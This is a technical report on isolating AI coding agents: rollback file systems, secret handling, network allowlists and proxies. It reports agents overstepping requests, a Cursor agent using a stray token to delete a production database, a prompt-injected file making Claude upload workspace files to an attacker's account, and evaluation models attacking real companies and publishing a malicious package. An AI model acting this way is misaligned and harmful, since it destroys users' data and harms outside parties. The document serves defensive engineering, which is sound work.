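Persistent environments are more convenient because the agent doesn't have to install the same tools and packages for every task. They also suit long tasks in which a server or database has to keep running. A reasonable compromise is to keep the low-risk parts that are slow to install in an image that the agent can't change, keep the source code in version control, and discard the rest after each task. Anthropic advises developers who keep an environment after an unattended run to review every location where the agent could write.

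### Damage inside the workspace

The expected loss of 0.2 units remains even with separate environments, because the agent can still damage the project it is working on. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep an ordinary request when no attacker is involved.

The researchers built 500 scenarios that an agent could complete without going beyond the request. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old-looking file with the only copy of the production credentials. An agent that deletes all five removes the rubbish but also destroys the credentials. The researchers used fixed rules to check each run's commands, tool calls and file changes for such oversteps. They ran four agent products with six models, about 7,500 runs in all, without a permission check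 on each action.

On the study's full set of 500 scenarios, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs. Rashidi cites 17.1% as the top rate, but that figure comes from a smaller test on 76 scenarios, in which Claude Code ran GLM-4.6. The requests in that test were benign, but the actions could be destructive. When the prompt no longer included a passage on what the agent was allowed to touch, the rate rose from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6.

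Telling the agent its limits did clearly help in the small test, but the effect may be much weaker in general. With GLM-4.6, the difference shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points on the larger set, where other features of the scenarios also varied. The rates may also be somewhat too high. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the rules had flagged were false alarms, all in one category of scenario.

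The product around the model seemed to matter even more. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in only 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, an open-source agent that asks before continuing. But *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, found overstepping in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, and the worst combination was OpenHands with the model GLM-5, at 57.2%. The researchers deliberately chose more of the scenarios that had already caused trouble and added small nudges to them, so the 19.51% figure doesn't mean that one in five everyday tasks goes wrong. Together, the two studies are good evidence that overstepping happens in all the products tested, but weak evidence about which product is safest.

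*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the review of file misuse that Rashidi cites. It covers 290 public reports by users and security researchers across 13 agent frameworks, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm.

Among the confirmed incidents and demonstrated attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project, where per-project isolation could have helped. In most of the others, people would have needed a way to undo damage inside the project. Where the outcome was known, the harm was unrecoverable in 40% of cases, repairable with substantial effort in 29%, and easy to repair in 31%. People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a file they quickly restored, so these shares probably overstate how serious a typical mistake is.

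### Snapshots and rollback

Developers usually rely on Git to undo mistakes. Git can restore any committed version of a file, but it doesn't save uncommitted work or files the developer has told it to ignore, which often include files that contain secrets. It also keeps its history in the project folder, where an agent with write access can delete it.

A snapshot saves the state of a whole folder or disk, and a rollback restores that state. Snapshots cover the files that Git ignores, but rolling a whole disk back an hour also erases whatever the developer wrote in that hour. Snapshots also need to be stored where the agent can't reach them. Qu, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which an agent in the editor Cursor erased a company's production database along with the backup on the same storage volume.

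Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent roll back its changes command by command. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a staging area and leaves the original alone. Later commands use the staged version, so a build or test behaves as if the change were real. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, and YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in case going back was a mistake. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes, and only the user can decide whether to apply them to the real files.

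The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and reversed it in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the task, but they stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them.

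A hurried user might approve those three as well. One of them deleted the source folder after copying it elsewhere, and the agent treated this as normal for a deployment. The test projects also had at most 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easier to notice than it would be among hundreds of changed files. But reviewing the actual changes once is a better use of the user's attention than answering dozens of command prompts.

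YoloFS didn't make routine work harder. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it, and average interruptions per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex had equally few interruptions without YoloFS and completed every task, so the improvement depends on the product. YoloFS's speed was close to that of an ordinary Linux file system. In a test based on real changes to the Linux kernel's code, applying more than 100,000 files at the end added 3.5 seconds.

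Rashidi describes DeltaBox, which speeds up rollback by saving only what has changed since the last snapshot. It restores a sandbox within a few milliseconds, which would let an agent try several approaches to a problem and quickly discard the failures.

None of these systems can undo effects outside the files they manage, such as the deletion of a record in a remote database or the leak of a secret to an attacker. YoloFS therefore pauses a command that tries to read a file in an unfamiliar location outside the project and asks the user about that file. In the researchers' tests, it didn't ask about files inside the project, so code could have read a production token in the project folder and sent it away before the user's final review.

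## Keeping SSH keys and API tokens out of the agent's hands

Rolling back files can't recall a secret that has left the laptop, so the developer has to decide beforehand what the agent can do with each secret. The agent may need to use a secret for its task, but it rarely needs to have a copy of it.

### Using a secret without possessing it

An API token works like a password. A program sends the whole token with each request, so code that can read the token can also copy it and use it elsewhere.

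An SSH key works differently, because the private key never has to be sent anywhere. To log in, a program uses the private key to sign data from the login exchange, and the server checks the signature against a public key it already has. The program doesn't need to hold the private key, because it can send the data to an SSH agent that holds the key and get a signature back. The signature covers an identifier for that connection, so code can't save it for a later login.

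Miller's *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol*, the standards document for communicating with an SSH agent, warns that an attacker who can't copy the keys may still be able to use them. The protocol doesn't authenticate programs that make requests, so any code that can contact the SSH agent can usually get as many signatures as it requests.

A credential broker keeps API tokens outside the sandbox and uses them on the agent's behalf. Code in the sandbox sends a request without the token, and the broker checks the destination, adds the token and forwards the request. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends this arrangement for third-party services.

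| Arrangement | Can code in the sandbox copy the secret? | Can it misuse the secret during the session? | What remains after the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret in a readable file or environment variable | Yes | Yes, for anything the secret permits | A copy that works until the secret expires or someone revokes it |
| Forwarded SSH agent | Normally not | Yes, on every server that accepts one of the keys | No copy of the key, but any changes to those servers |
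| Credential broker | Not unless a service returns it in a reply | Yes, through any request the broker allows | No copy of the token, but the effects of those requests |
| No access | No | No | Nothing |

Giving the agent no keys or tokens is often practical. An agent can fix a failing test without them, and the developer can upload the result afterwards. Tests that need a database can use a temporary one with a throwaway password. This approach doesn't work when the task requires access to a remote system, such as finding out why a live server is slow.

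Some teams keep secrets out of their source code by using a secrets manager, a service that stores them encrypted and releases them to approved programs. But OpenAI warns that if the secrets manager places a token in the sandbox's environment, code that the agent writes can still read it. That token then belongs in the first row of the table.

### Limits of SSH agents and brokers

Miller advises against forwarding an SSH agent by default or to any machine the user doesn't fully trust. He is writing about remote servers, but a container where a coding agent installs strangers' packages deserves no more trust than a remote server. The Dev Containers extension for VS Code forwards a running SSH agent automatically, so a developer may be going against this advice without knowing it.

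Code that can use a key but not read it can sometimes still gain lasting access. If the key opens a shell on a server, the code needs only one login to add the attacker's own key to the server's list of accepted keys. In a persistent container, malicious code can also wait, for weeks if necessary, until the developer next connects the SSH agent.

The SSH agent protocol has standard options to delete a key after a set number of seconds or to ask the user to confirm each signature. Confirmation prevents silent use, but it adds another approval prompt, and malicious code can time its request for a moment when the developer expects one. A better option is to run a separate SSH agent for each project, holding only a key for that project's repository. An attacker who manages to use that key can then access only that repository.

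A broker takes more work to set up because it has to read a request before it can add a token, and most API requests are encrypted. The encrypted connection therefore has to end at the broker, which opens a second one to the service. According to Anthropic's June 2026 documentation, Claude Code's built-in proxy checks only the destination's name and doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't act as a broker. A developer would have to connect a custom proxy.

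A broker that can read requests can also restrict them. For example, it could let the agent list a customer's orders but not delete them. Without such rules, code in the sandbox can do as much damage during the session as it could with a copy of the token. The broker must also refuse requests that create new tokens, because the code could otherwise read a new token in the reply and keep it.

Some secrets have to be inside the sandbox. In the setup OpenAI describes, the sandbox needs a key to connect to OpenAI's service, and the agent's code can read that key. OpenAI limits the damage by giving the key only one permission, to connect environments. The developer's main application key stays outside the sandbox.

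### What agents can read by default

Anthropic's documentation states that the broad read access in Claude Code's shell sandbox includes the SSH folder and the AWS credentials file.

Codex has similarly broad read access, even on Windows, where providing it takes extra work. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that commands there run under separate user accounts, which normally couldn't open the developer's profile folder. The set-up program gives the accounts permission to read it because OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to have the same read access as the developer. However, the program encrypts the accounts' passwords and stores them where the accounts can't read them.

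With these defaults, only the network rules protect the SSH key on the ten-project laptop. A malicious script can read the key file, but it can't do anything with the contents until it can send them somewhere. OpenAI blocks network access for Codex commands by default, which is strong protection until the agent needs to download a package and the developer allows a destination. If that destination also accepts uploads, allowing it exposes the SSH key.

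A complete network block also has a gap, because it applies only to the commands. The orchestrator runs outside the sandbox and sends each command's output to the model. If a command prints the key, the key enters the prompt and reaches the company that runs the model. The model could then pass the key to a tool outside the shell sandbox, such as one that fetches web pages.

Developers often put tokens in environment variables, the named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. Rules about files don't protect these variables, and commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit them by default. An optional setting removes credentials for Anthropic and the cloud providers, but a database password stored in another variable would presumably remain.

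Developers who restrict read access should block the whole home folder and then allow the current project, because blocking only the SSH and AWS folders leaves tokens in any overlooked file readable. In Claude Code, the sandbox's own setting applies only to commands, while a deny rule in the permission settings also covers the built-in tool for reading files.

These rules can fail without an obvious sign. A Claude Code user can reopen a path that a company administrator blocked, unless the administrator has also locked the list of readable paths. Codex's permission profiles, which can hide the SSH folder, were still in beta in July 2026, and OpenAI warns that they don't combine with its older sandbox settings. If any configuration file Codex loads contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex normally uses the older settings and ignores the profile. A developer can check whether a folder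 is blocked by putting a harmless file in it and asking the agent to read the file.

Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, an encrypted store managed by the operating system, and they never enter the virtual machine. The virtual machine gets a token with fewer permissions. Code running there could copy the token, but it stops working when the session ends.

### Why intent-based defences missed the phishing prompt

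In 24 of 25 runs of the February 2026 phishing exercise, Claude followed a prompt that an employee had pasted, encoded the employee's AWS credentials and sent them to an outside server. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result shows that this prompt worked reliably but doesn't measure how often phishing works in general.

Anthropic's model-level defences check for departures from the user's intent, and there were none to flag because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor would have done the same with that script.

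A classifier could instead flag every transfer of credentials to an unfamiliar server, whoever asked for it. That might have caught this prompt. But developers sometimes have good reason to send credentials to a new server, such as when they set up a deployment, so the classifier would have to infer which transfers are legitimate. It would also have to recognize the credentials after they were encoded. A rule that stops the agent from reading the credentials file avoids both problems.

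Whether Claude Code's sandbox would have stopped the attack depends on its settings. With the sandbox on and default settings, a command could have read the credentials file. Claude Code would then have asked the employee to approve the new destination, and the employee, who had just agreed to run the whole prompt, might have approved that too. An administrator can set Claude Code to block unlisted destinations without asking, which would have stopped the transfer. Blocking reads of the AWS folder would have prevented the command from reading the credentials at all.

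A broker would have kept the credentials out of the file. But the attacker could have changed the prompt to instruct Claude to copy data out of the cloud account through the broker, and then only limits on what the broker permits would have helped.

The prompt remained dangerous after the exercise. Researchers shared it in Anthropic's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The team added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

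### The secrets that Shai-Hulud collected

Poisoned packages collect secrets too, and recent attacks show which ones they look for.

Shai-Hulud is a series of attacks on npm, the largest registry of JavaScript packages. The first wave began on 15 September 2025. Wiz, a cloud security company, found that the malicious packages ran a script after installation. The script searched for secrets with TruffleHog, a legitimate tool made for that purpose, and collected environment variables. On cloud servers, it also looked for keys in the metadata service, an internal address where a server can request credentials for itself. A sandbox that hides every credentials file would still leak these keys if code inside it could reach that address.

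CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports that malware compromised more than 500 packages and targeted GitHub access tokens and keys for AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. The malware sent a developer's secrets to the attacker and also published them in a public GitHub repository. It then logged in to npm as the developer, added its code to their other packages and published new versions, which infected more developers.

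The alert doesn't mention SSH keys, so a developer who protects only the SSH folder would leave the main targets exposed. A second wave in November 2025 had similar targets. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* lists npm tokens and credentials for CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. Kroll found over 18,000 public repositories of stolen data and cites outside estimates of up to 28,000.

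GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked secrets, counted 278 secrets that the first wave had published. Ninety came from compromised local systems and 188 from malicious GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs. Half of the 278 were temporary GitHub tokens that expired when the job ended. Developers had revoked most of the other 139 by the time of the analysis, but 37 still worked.

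Revocation seems to have been less complete after the second wave. IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* cites Wiz's finding that more than 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked on 1 December. Attackers can use such tokens to start the next attack, and Wiz believes the first wave grew out of GitHub tokens stolen in a different campaign a few weeks earlier.

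Temporary tokens don't stop an attacker who acts immediately. Akamai, a network and security company, describes a 2026 wave of attacks that exploited the build system of TanStack, a JavaScript project. The attackers placed code in a cache that the project's release job used. Eight hours later, a maintainer approved an ordinary change, which started the release job and ran the attackers' code. The code took temporary tokens from the job's memory and exchanged them for permission to publish on npm, so the attackers didn't need a stored npm token.

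CISA advised affected organisations to rotate all developer credentials immediately, which means replacing each one and cancelling the old one. On the ten-project laptop, the developer would have to replace 12 secrets: the SSH key, the cloud credentials and ten production tokens. Replacing fewer wouldn't be safe, because the developer couldn't easily tell which ones the script had read. If the package had run in a container that held only the first project and its token, the developer would have to replace only that token. If a broker held the token instead, the developer could keep it but would need to check the broker's records for harmful requests.

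### A valid token and a deleted database

An agent can do serious damage with a secret without copying or sending it anywhere. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a user's production database during a declared freeze on changes. A case from April 2026 is better documented because both the customer and the hosting provider published accounts.

Crane, the founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, gives the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an API token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single request to Railway, the hosting provider. The volume held the production database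 and its backups, and the request deleted both in nine seconds, according to Crane.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and reports that the company later recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Crane wrote his account before the recovery, so his description of the loss was accurate that day but doesn't reflect the final outcome.

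The two accounts also differ on whether the token had to have full access. PocketOS had created it to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no scopes, so every token had complete access. Abdelwahab says that tokens could be limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

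Crane quotes the agent as saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation fits the facts, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the model produced it afterwards, in answer to a question. It is clearer that written rules didn't prevent the deletion, since Crane reports that the project's configuration included explicit safety rules.

A sandbox might have prevented the agent from finding the token, but neither account gives the file's exact location. A sandbox that blocked reads outside the project folder would have hidden the file if it was stored elsewhere, but per-project isolation would have made no difference if the file was inside the folder.

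Once the agent had the token, a sandbox could do little to prevent the deletion. An agent that manages a staging environment on Railway has a legitimate reason to contact Railway, and the harmful request went there too. The token was valid, so Railway's API treated the request like one from any deployment script. The deletion happened on Railway's servers, which the laptop's sandbox doesn't control.

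### Scope, lifetime and revocation

When an agent does nothing that isolation would block, the damage it can do depends on the token's permissions. A token limited to staging presumably could not have deleted the production volume.

Limiting a token to one environment isn't always enough. If the web domains belonged to the production system, PocketOS needed a production token to manage them. Outside apps can request more detailed permissions, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe any ordinary token that can manage domains but not delete volumes. Crane's demand that providers let customers limit tokens by operation is therefore still reasonable, even if he was wrong that Railway offered no scopes at all.

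Production access should also be separate from the agent's everyday work. An agent that works on staging doesn't need a production credential. A release system outside the sandbox can hold the credential and apply changes after someone has reviewed them. This is slower, and it works less well for an agent that diagnoses live problems. Such an agent could have read-only production access and submit its fixes for approval, although read-only access still lets it see customers' data.

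A short lifetime limits how long an attacker can use a stolen token. A token stolen at a random point in its life stays valid for half its lifetime on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day token and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. If the developer discovers the theft and revokes the token after two days, the attacker can use a 90-day token for about two days, but a one-hour token will already have expired.

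Neither lifetime would have stopped an agent that had a fresh token and needed only nine seconds. A short lifetime might still have helped at PocketOS, because the token was left over from another job and could have expired before the agent found it. Short-lived tokens have to be replaced, and the component that issues the replacements has to be outside the sandbox. Otherwise, an attacker can copy the long-lived credential used to request them.

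Revocation works best when each agent has its own token. If the ten projects and their release systems all share one token, revoking it to stop a compromised agent would also interrupt everything else, so the developer might hesitate. Anthropic avoids this in Cowork by using a session token that can be revoked without revoking the user's own credentials. Separate tokens also make it easier to trace a harmful request to the session that made it.

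The provider can also make deletions reversible. Before the incident, Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway later added the same delay to the API. The delay protects against a confused agent or an attacker who wants to destroy data, but not against an attacker who only wants to read it. If a provider offers no such delay, developers can keep a backup under a separate account whose credentials the agent never sees.

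## Network access and what an allowlist grants

An attacker who wants to steal data has to get it out of the sandbox, usually over the network. Most sandboxes that permit any outbound network traffic, called egress, restrict it to an allowlist of permitted destinations.

### How a request gets out

Suppose the tests in the first project on the ten-project laptop need a package that isn't installed yet. The agent runs a package manager in a sandbox with no direct network connection. In Claude Code on Linux, the request goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the code inside:

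1. The package manager runs in a network namespace with no interface to the outside, so it can't contact the package registry directly.
2. Environment variables tell it to send its requests to a local address instead. A relay program called socat listens there, inside the sandbox.
3. Socat passes the request through a Unix socket to the proxy, which runs on the host and has normal network access.
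4. The proxy looks for the requested server's name in the allowlist. If the name is missing, Claude Code asks the user, or refuses if an administrator has locked the list.
5. If the allowlist or the user permits the request, the proxy finds the server's address, opens a connection and copies data in both directions.

The security comes from the missing network interface. A malicious program can ignore the proxy environment variables, but then it has no connection. If a developer set the variables but left the direct connection in place, only programs that read those variables would use the proxy.

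### What the proxy can check

Most web traffic is encrypted, but a program first has to send the proxy the name and port of the server it will connect to. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can check that name and measure how much data passes. It can't determine which page the program requests, whether the program is downloading or uploading, or whose account it is using.

The requested name can be misleading because many websites share the servers of one large content delivery network. In domain fronting, a program gives the proxy the name of a permitted site on such a network, then asks for a different site inside the encrypted connection. Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox could reach unlisted servers this way. Some networks reject mismatched names, so the technique doesn't work everywhere.

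A proxy that decrypts traffic sits between two encrypted connections, as a credential broker does. It presents its own certificate in place of the website's, and the developer configures the sandbox to trust that certificate. The proxy can then check the page address, the method (roughly, whether the request reads or changes something), the login token and the content.

A proxy that decrypts traffic handles every password in it in readable form, which makes the proxy a valuable target. Decryption also breaks programs that accept only particular certificates. It can't reveal data that the code encrypted before sending, so searching the content for secrets is unreliable. Rules that limit which account and functions a request may use are more dependable.

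### Name lookups and other protocols

Before a program connects to a server, the program or a proxy has to look up the server's numeric address in the domain name system (DNS). These lookups can leak data even if the sandbox blocks every other connection. A program can put stolen data in a name under an attacker's domain, and the ordinary lookup service will forward that name to the attacker's server. A name can have up to 253 characters, so a short SSH key would fit into a handful of lookups. The sandbox should therefore block direct lookups and let the proxy look up only approved names.

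The proxy also has to check the address that a permitted name resolves to, because it could be internal, such as the address of the metadata service where Shai-Hulud searched for cloud keys. Requests that use a numeric address instead of a name need a rule too, or they may bypass a list that contains only names.

Databases and SSH don't use HTTP, so Claude Code has a second proxy port for SOCKS, a protocol that can relay many kinds of connection. For SSH, the proxy can check the server and port but can't read the session, because SSH has its own encryption and the certificate that lets a proxy decrypt web traffic doesn't work on it. A rule that permits SSH to a code host therefore permits uploads as well as downloads, unless the host restricts the key. The safest default is to block protocols that the proxy can't handle.

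### Data going out and code coming in

With network access, code in a sandbox can send out a key or a customer's records, and it can download a malicious package or a web page with planted instructions. Anthropic cited both leaks and malware downloads as reasons for restricting the network when it introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025.

Data leaks and poisoned packages need different rules. A ban on uploads doesn't stop a poisoned package, and it doesn't fully prevent leaks either, because code can put a secret in the address of a download request. The leak succeeds if the attacker runs the server or can read its logs. A download-only rule is therefore much safer for a reputable package registry than for an unknown website.

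File and network restrictions also depend on each other. If an agent has broad read access, the network rules have to keep secrets from leaving. The network rules in turn depend on write restrictions, because a command that can write outside the workspace could add a line to the shell's start-up file that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

Anthropic advises users to check whether making a folder writable, allowing a broad domain or exempting a command from the sandbox undoes a restriction elsewhere. Exempted commands are the easiest to misjudge. On macOS, some command-line tools for GitHub and cloud services may fail to verify certificates inside the sandbox, and Anthropic suggests running them outside it. If such a tool reads instructions from a file in the workspace, the agent can edit that file, and the tool will follow the changed instructions outside the sandbox.

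### The Claude Cowork leak

Claude Cowork's allowlist included `api.anthropic.com`, the address programs use to send requests to Anthropic's models, because Cowork can't work without it. People often treat an allowlist as a list of safe destinations, and by that reasoning a company's own service should be the safest entry.

An outside party showed Anthropic how an attacker could use this entry to steal files. The attacker placed a file in the user's workspace that contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account through Anthropic's Files API. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was permitted.

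When Anthropic allowed access to its own API from inside the virtual machine, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. No code escaped from the virtual machine. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant", because it lets the code inside use every function at that destination.

The case undermines Anthropic's October 2025 claim that sandboxing would keep a compromised Claude Code from stealing SSH keys or contacting an attacker's server. Claude Code is a different product and starts with no permitted domains, so the claim may hold until the user approves one. After that, the attacker doesn't need a server of their own if a permitted service will store the data for them.

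Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API. This proxy passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that code in the sandbox could use to make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The sandbox now checks which account a request uses as well as where it goes.

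Anthropic put the proxy in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request. A request with the attacker's key appears normal at the server, and it can be identified as coming from someone else's session only from the virtual machine's side. But code with root access in the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy. If the host still checked only the destination, the original leak might then work again. Anthropic could reduce this risk by repeating the token check on the host, although the host would then have to decrypt the traffic too.

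Anthropic's view that the leak shows custom components are weaker than established ones seems only partly right. The custom proxy enforced its rule correctly, but the mistake was in what the rule covered. A well-tested proxy with the same list of names would have let the same request through.

Anthropic also says that its model-level defences had nothing unusual to catch. This is more convincing for the phishing exercise, in which the user supplied the instruction, than for Cowork, in which the instructions came from a file and told Claude to use an unfamiliar key. A model could in principle have questioned those instructions. The proxy still needed fixing, because a model that usually notices such instructions will sometimes miss them.

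### Code hosts and package registries

A developer might allow `github.com` so that the agent can download a library. The same entry lets code upload files to any repository, open public issues and post comments, if it has an account with permission to do so. An attacker can supply the account, as in the Cowork case. Hiding the developer's GitHub token therefore protects the developer's repositories, but code can still use GitHub to send data out of the sandbox.

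Anthropic built a Git proxy for Claude Code on the web, which runs sessions on Anthropic's servers, to limit what the agent can do on GitHub. The agent's Git program logs in to the proxy with a credential that works only there. The proxy checks the repository and makes sure that a push goes only to the branch set for the session. It then adds the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

This proxy would reject an upload to an attacker's repository, but it couldn't stop the agent from committing a secret to its permitted branch. If the repository is public, anyone could read the secret there. The developer also has to keep secrets out of the agent's reach or review the branch before making it public.

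A public package registry lets people publish packages as well as download them, so a rule that permits the whole registry lets an agent with an account publish one. A mirror, a separate server that holds copies of the packages, can offer only downloads.

A mirror is a program with its own flaws and network access. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), an analysis by the code-hosting company's threat researchers, argues that if code can take over a destination on the allowlist, it can reach everything that destination can reach. An attacker who takes over a mirror with full internet access can therefore reach the whole internet, even if the sandbox can contact only the mirror. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July 2026 through a package service of this kind.

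### Evaluations with open network access

Two sets of incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 show what capable models may do when the network is open. In both, the models were trying to solve cybersecurity exercises and ran without some of the safeguards their developers normally use to block misuse.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The exercises asked a model to find a secret on another machine. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments run by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left it open. Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed:

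- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain matched the name of the exercise's fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
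- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't a reliable rate of misbehaviour. The review covered runs in which Claude could have had internet access, whether or not it did, and the search missed some transcripts. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs.

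Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it said that the models treated real systems as part of a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it said that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the systems were simulated. In follow-up experiments with the Mythos 5 run, making it clearer that the environment was real didn't meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

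The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that researchers deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a real attacker. The researchers also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

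Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Such actions occurred in about 21% of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and 3% of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These rates are weak evidence of how the models would behave elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left online. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope.

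OpenAI, whose models were also involved in both settings, describes AISI's internet access as intentional and Irregular's as a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* draws the same distinction.

Neither case measures how strong a sandbox is. To measure that, researchers have to close a route and count how often code gets through anyway, as SandboxEscapeBench does for containers with planted weaknesses. Irregular's environments had an open route, so the models didn't have to break a barrier. AISI isolated its agents from its other systems with virtual machines, but no agent tried to break out, so the result doesn't show whether the virtual machines would have withstood an attempt.

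The cases show that someone has to confirm that the network is closed. The prompts at Irregular said there was no internet access, but saying so didn't block it, and it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as fictional. Anthropic says that checking every network path beforehand could have helped reveal the problem, and that it believes the incidents would not have occurred with the intended isolation. A developer can do a simple version of this check by trying to reach a website that isn't on the allowlist from inside the sandbox, both by name and by numeric address, and confirming that each attempt fails.

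Monitoring caught the problem late in both cases. AISI's agents began acting out of scope on 25 July, and its security team noticed on 28 July, when data left through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't detected the intrusions on their own.

### What each remedy costs

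| Remedy | What it prevents | What remains possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Direct leaks, downloads and attacks on outside systems | Leaks through the orchestrator or tools outside the sandbox | Tasks that need a remote service fail |
| Preloaded dependencies, with the network off | The same, while ordinary builds and tests still work | Harm inside the sandbox from a package that was already poisoned | Someone has to rebuild the image when dependencies change |
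| Read-only mirror | Publishing packages and contacting other servers | Poisoned downloads and attacks on the mirror | Someone has to run, update and protect the mirror |
| Limits on methods, paths and accounts | Unneeded functions at a permitted service | Misuse of the functions that remain | Decryption and detailed rules for each service |
| Limits on what the proxy or mirror can reach | Wider internet access for an attacker who takes it over | Attacks on the few servers it can still contact | A second allowlist to maintain |

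Turning the network off is the easiest remedy to set up and the hardest to get wrong. An agent fixing a failing test often needs no network access once the project's packages are installed. A trusted process can download them beforehand and store them in the sandbox's image. A malicious package can still damage the workspace, but it can't send the first project's production token anywhere by itself.

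Preloading packages becomes inconvenient when the agent needs one that was left out. Opening the whole internet for one download would grant far more access than the agent needs, so a package mirror is usually a better next step. The mirror can also hold back new releases for a few days, which gives other people time to discover a malicious one. This would also delay urgent security fixes, so someone needs a way to let those through early.

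Rules about methods and paths are useful when the agent has to work with a live service. They need careful writing because the method doesn't always show what a request does. Git, for example, uses POST, a method that usually sends or changes data, both for uploads and for part of an ordinary download. Blocking POST would break downloads, so the proxy has to check the path too. A service can also add functions later, so the rules should list what the agent may use and block everything else.

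For package services, GitLab recommends blocking the administration, configuration and token-renewal functions, because a program that only downloads packages never needs them. It also recommends limiting the service's outgoing connections to the registries it copies from. This limit takes little effort and still helps when an attacker has found an unknown flaw in the service. GitLab advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the public internet.

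Monitoring is easier when the permitted traffic is simple. GitLab describes normal traffic to a package proxy as short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed. It suggests alerts for large outgoing transfers, long connections and repeated requests for missing packages. An alert for large transfers could catch someone copying a customer database but would miss an SSH key, which is a few kilobytes at most.

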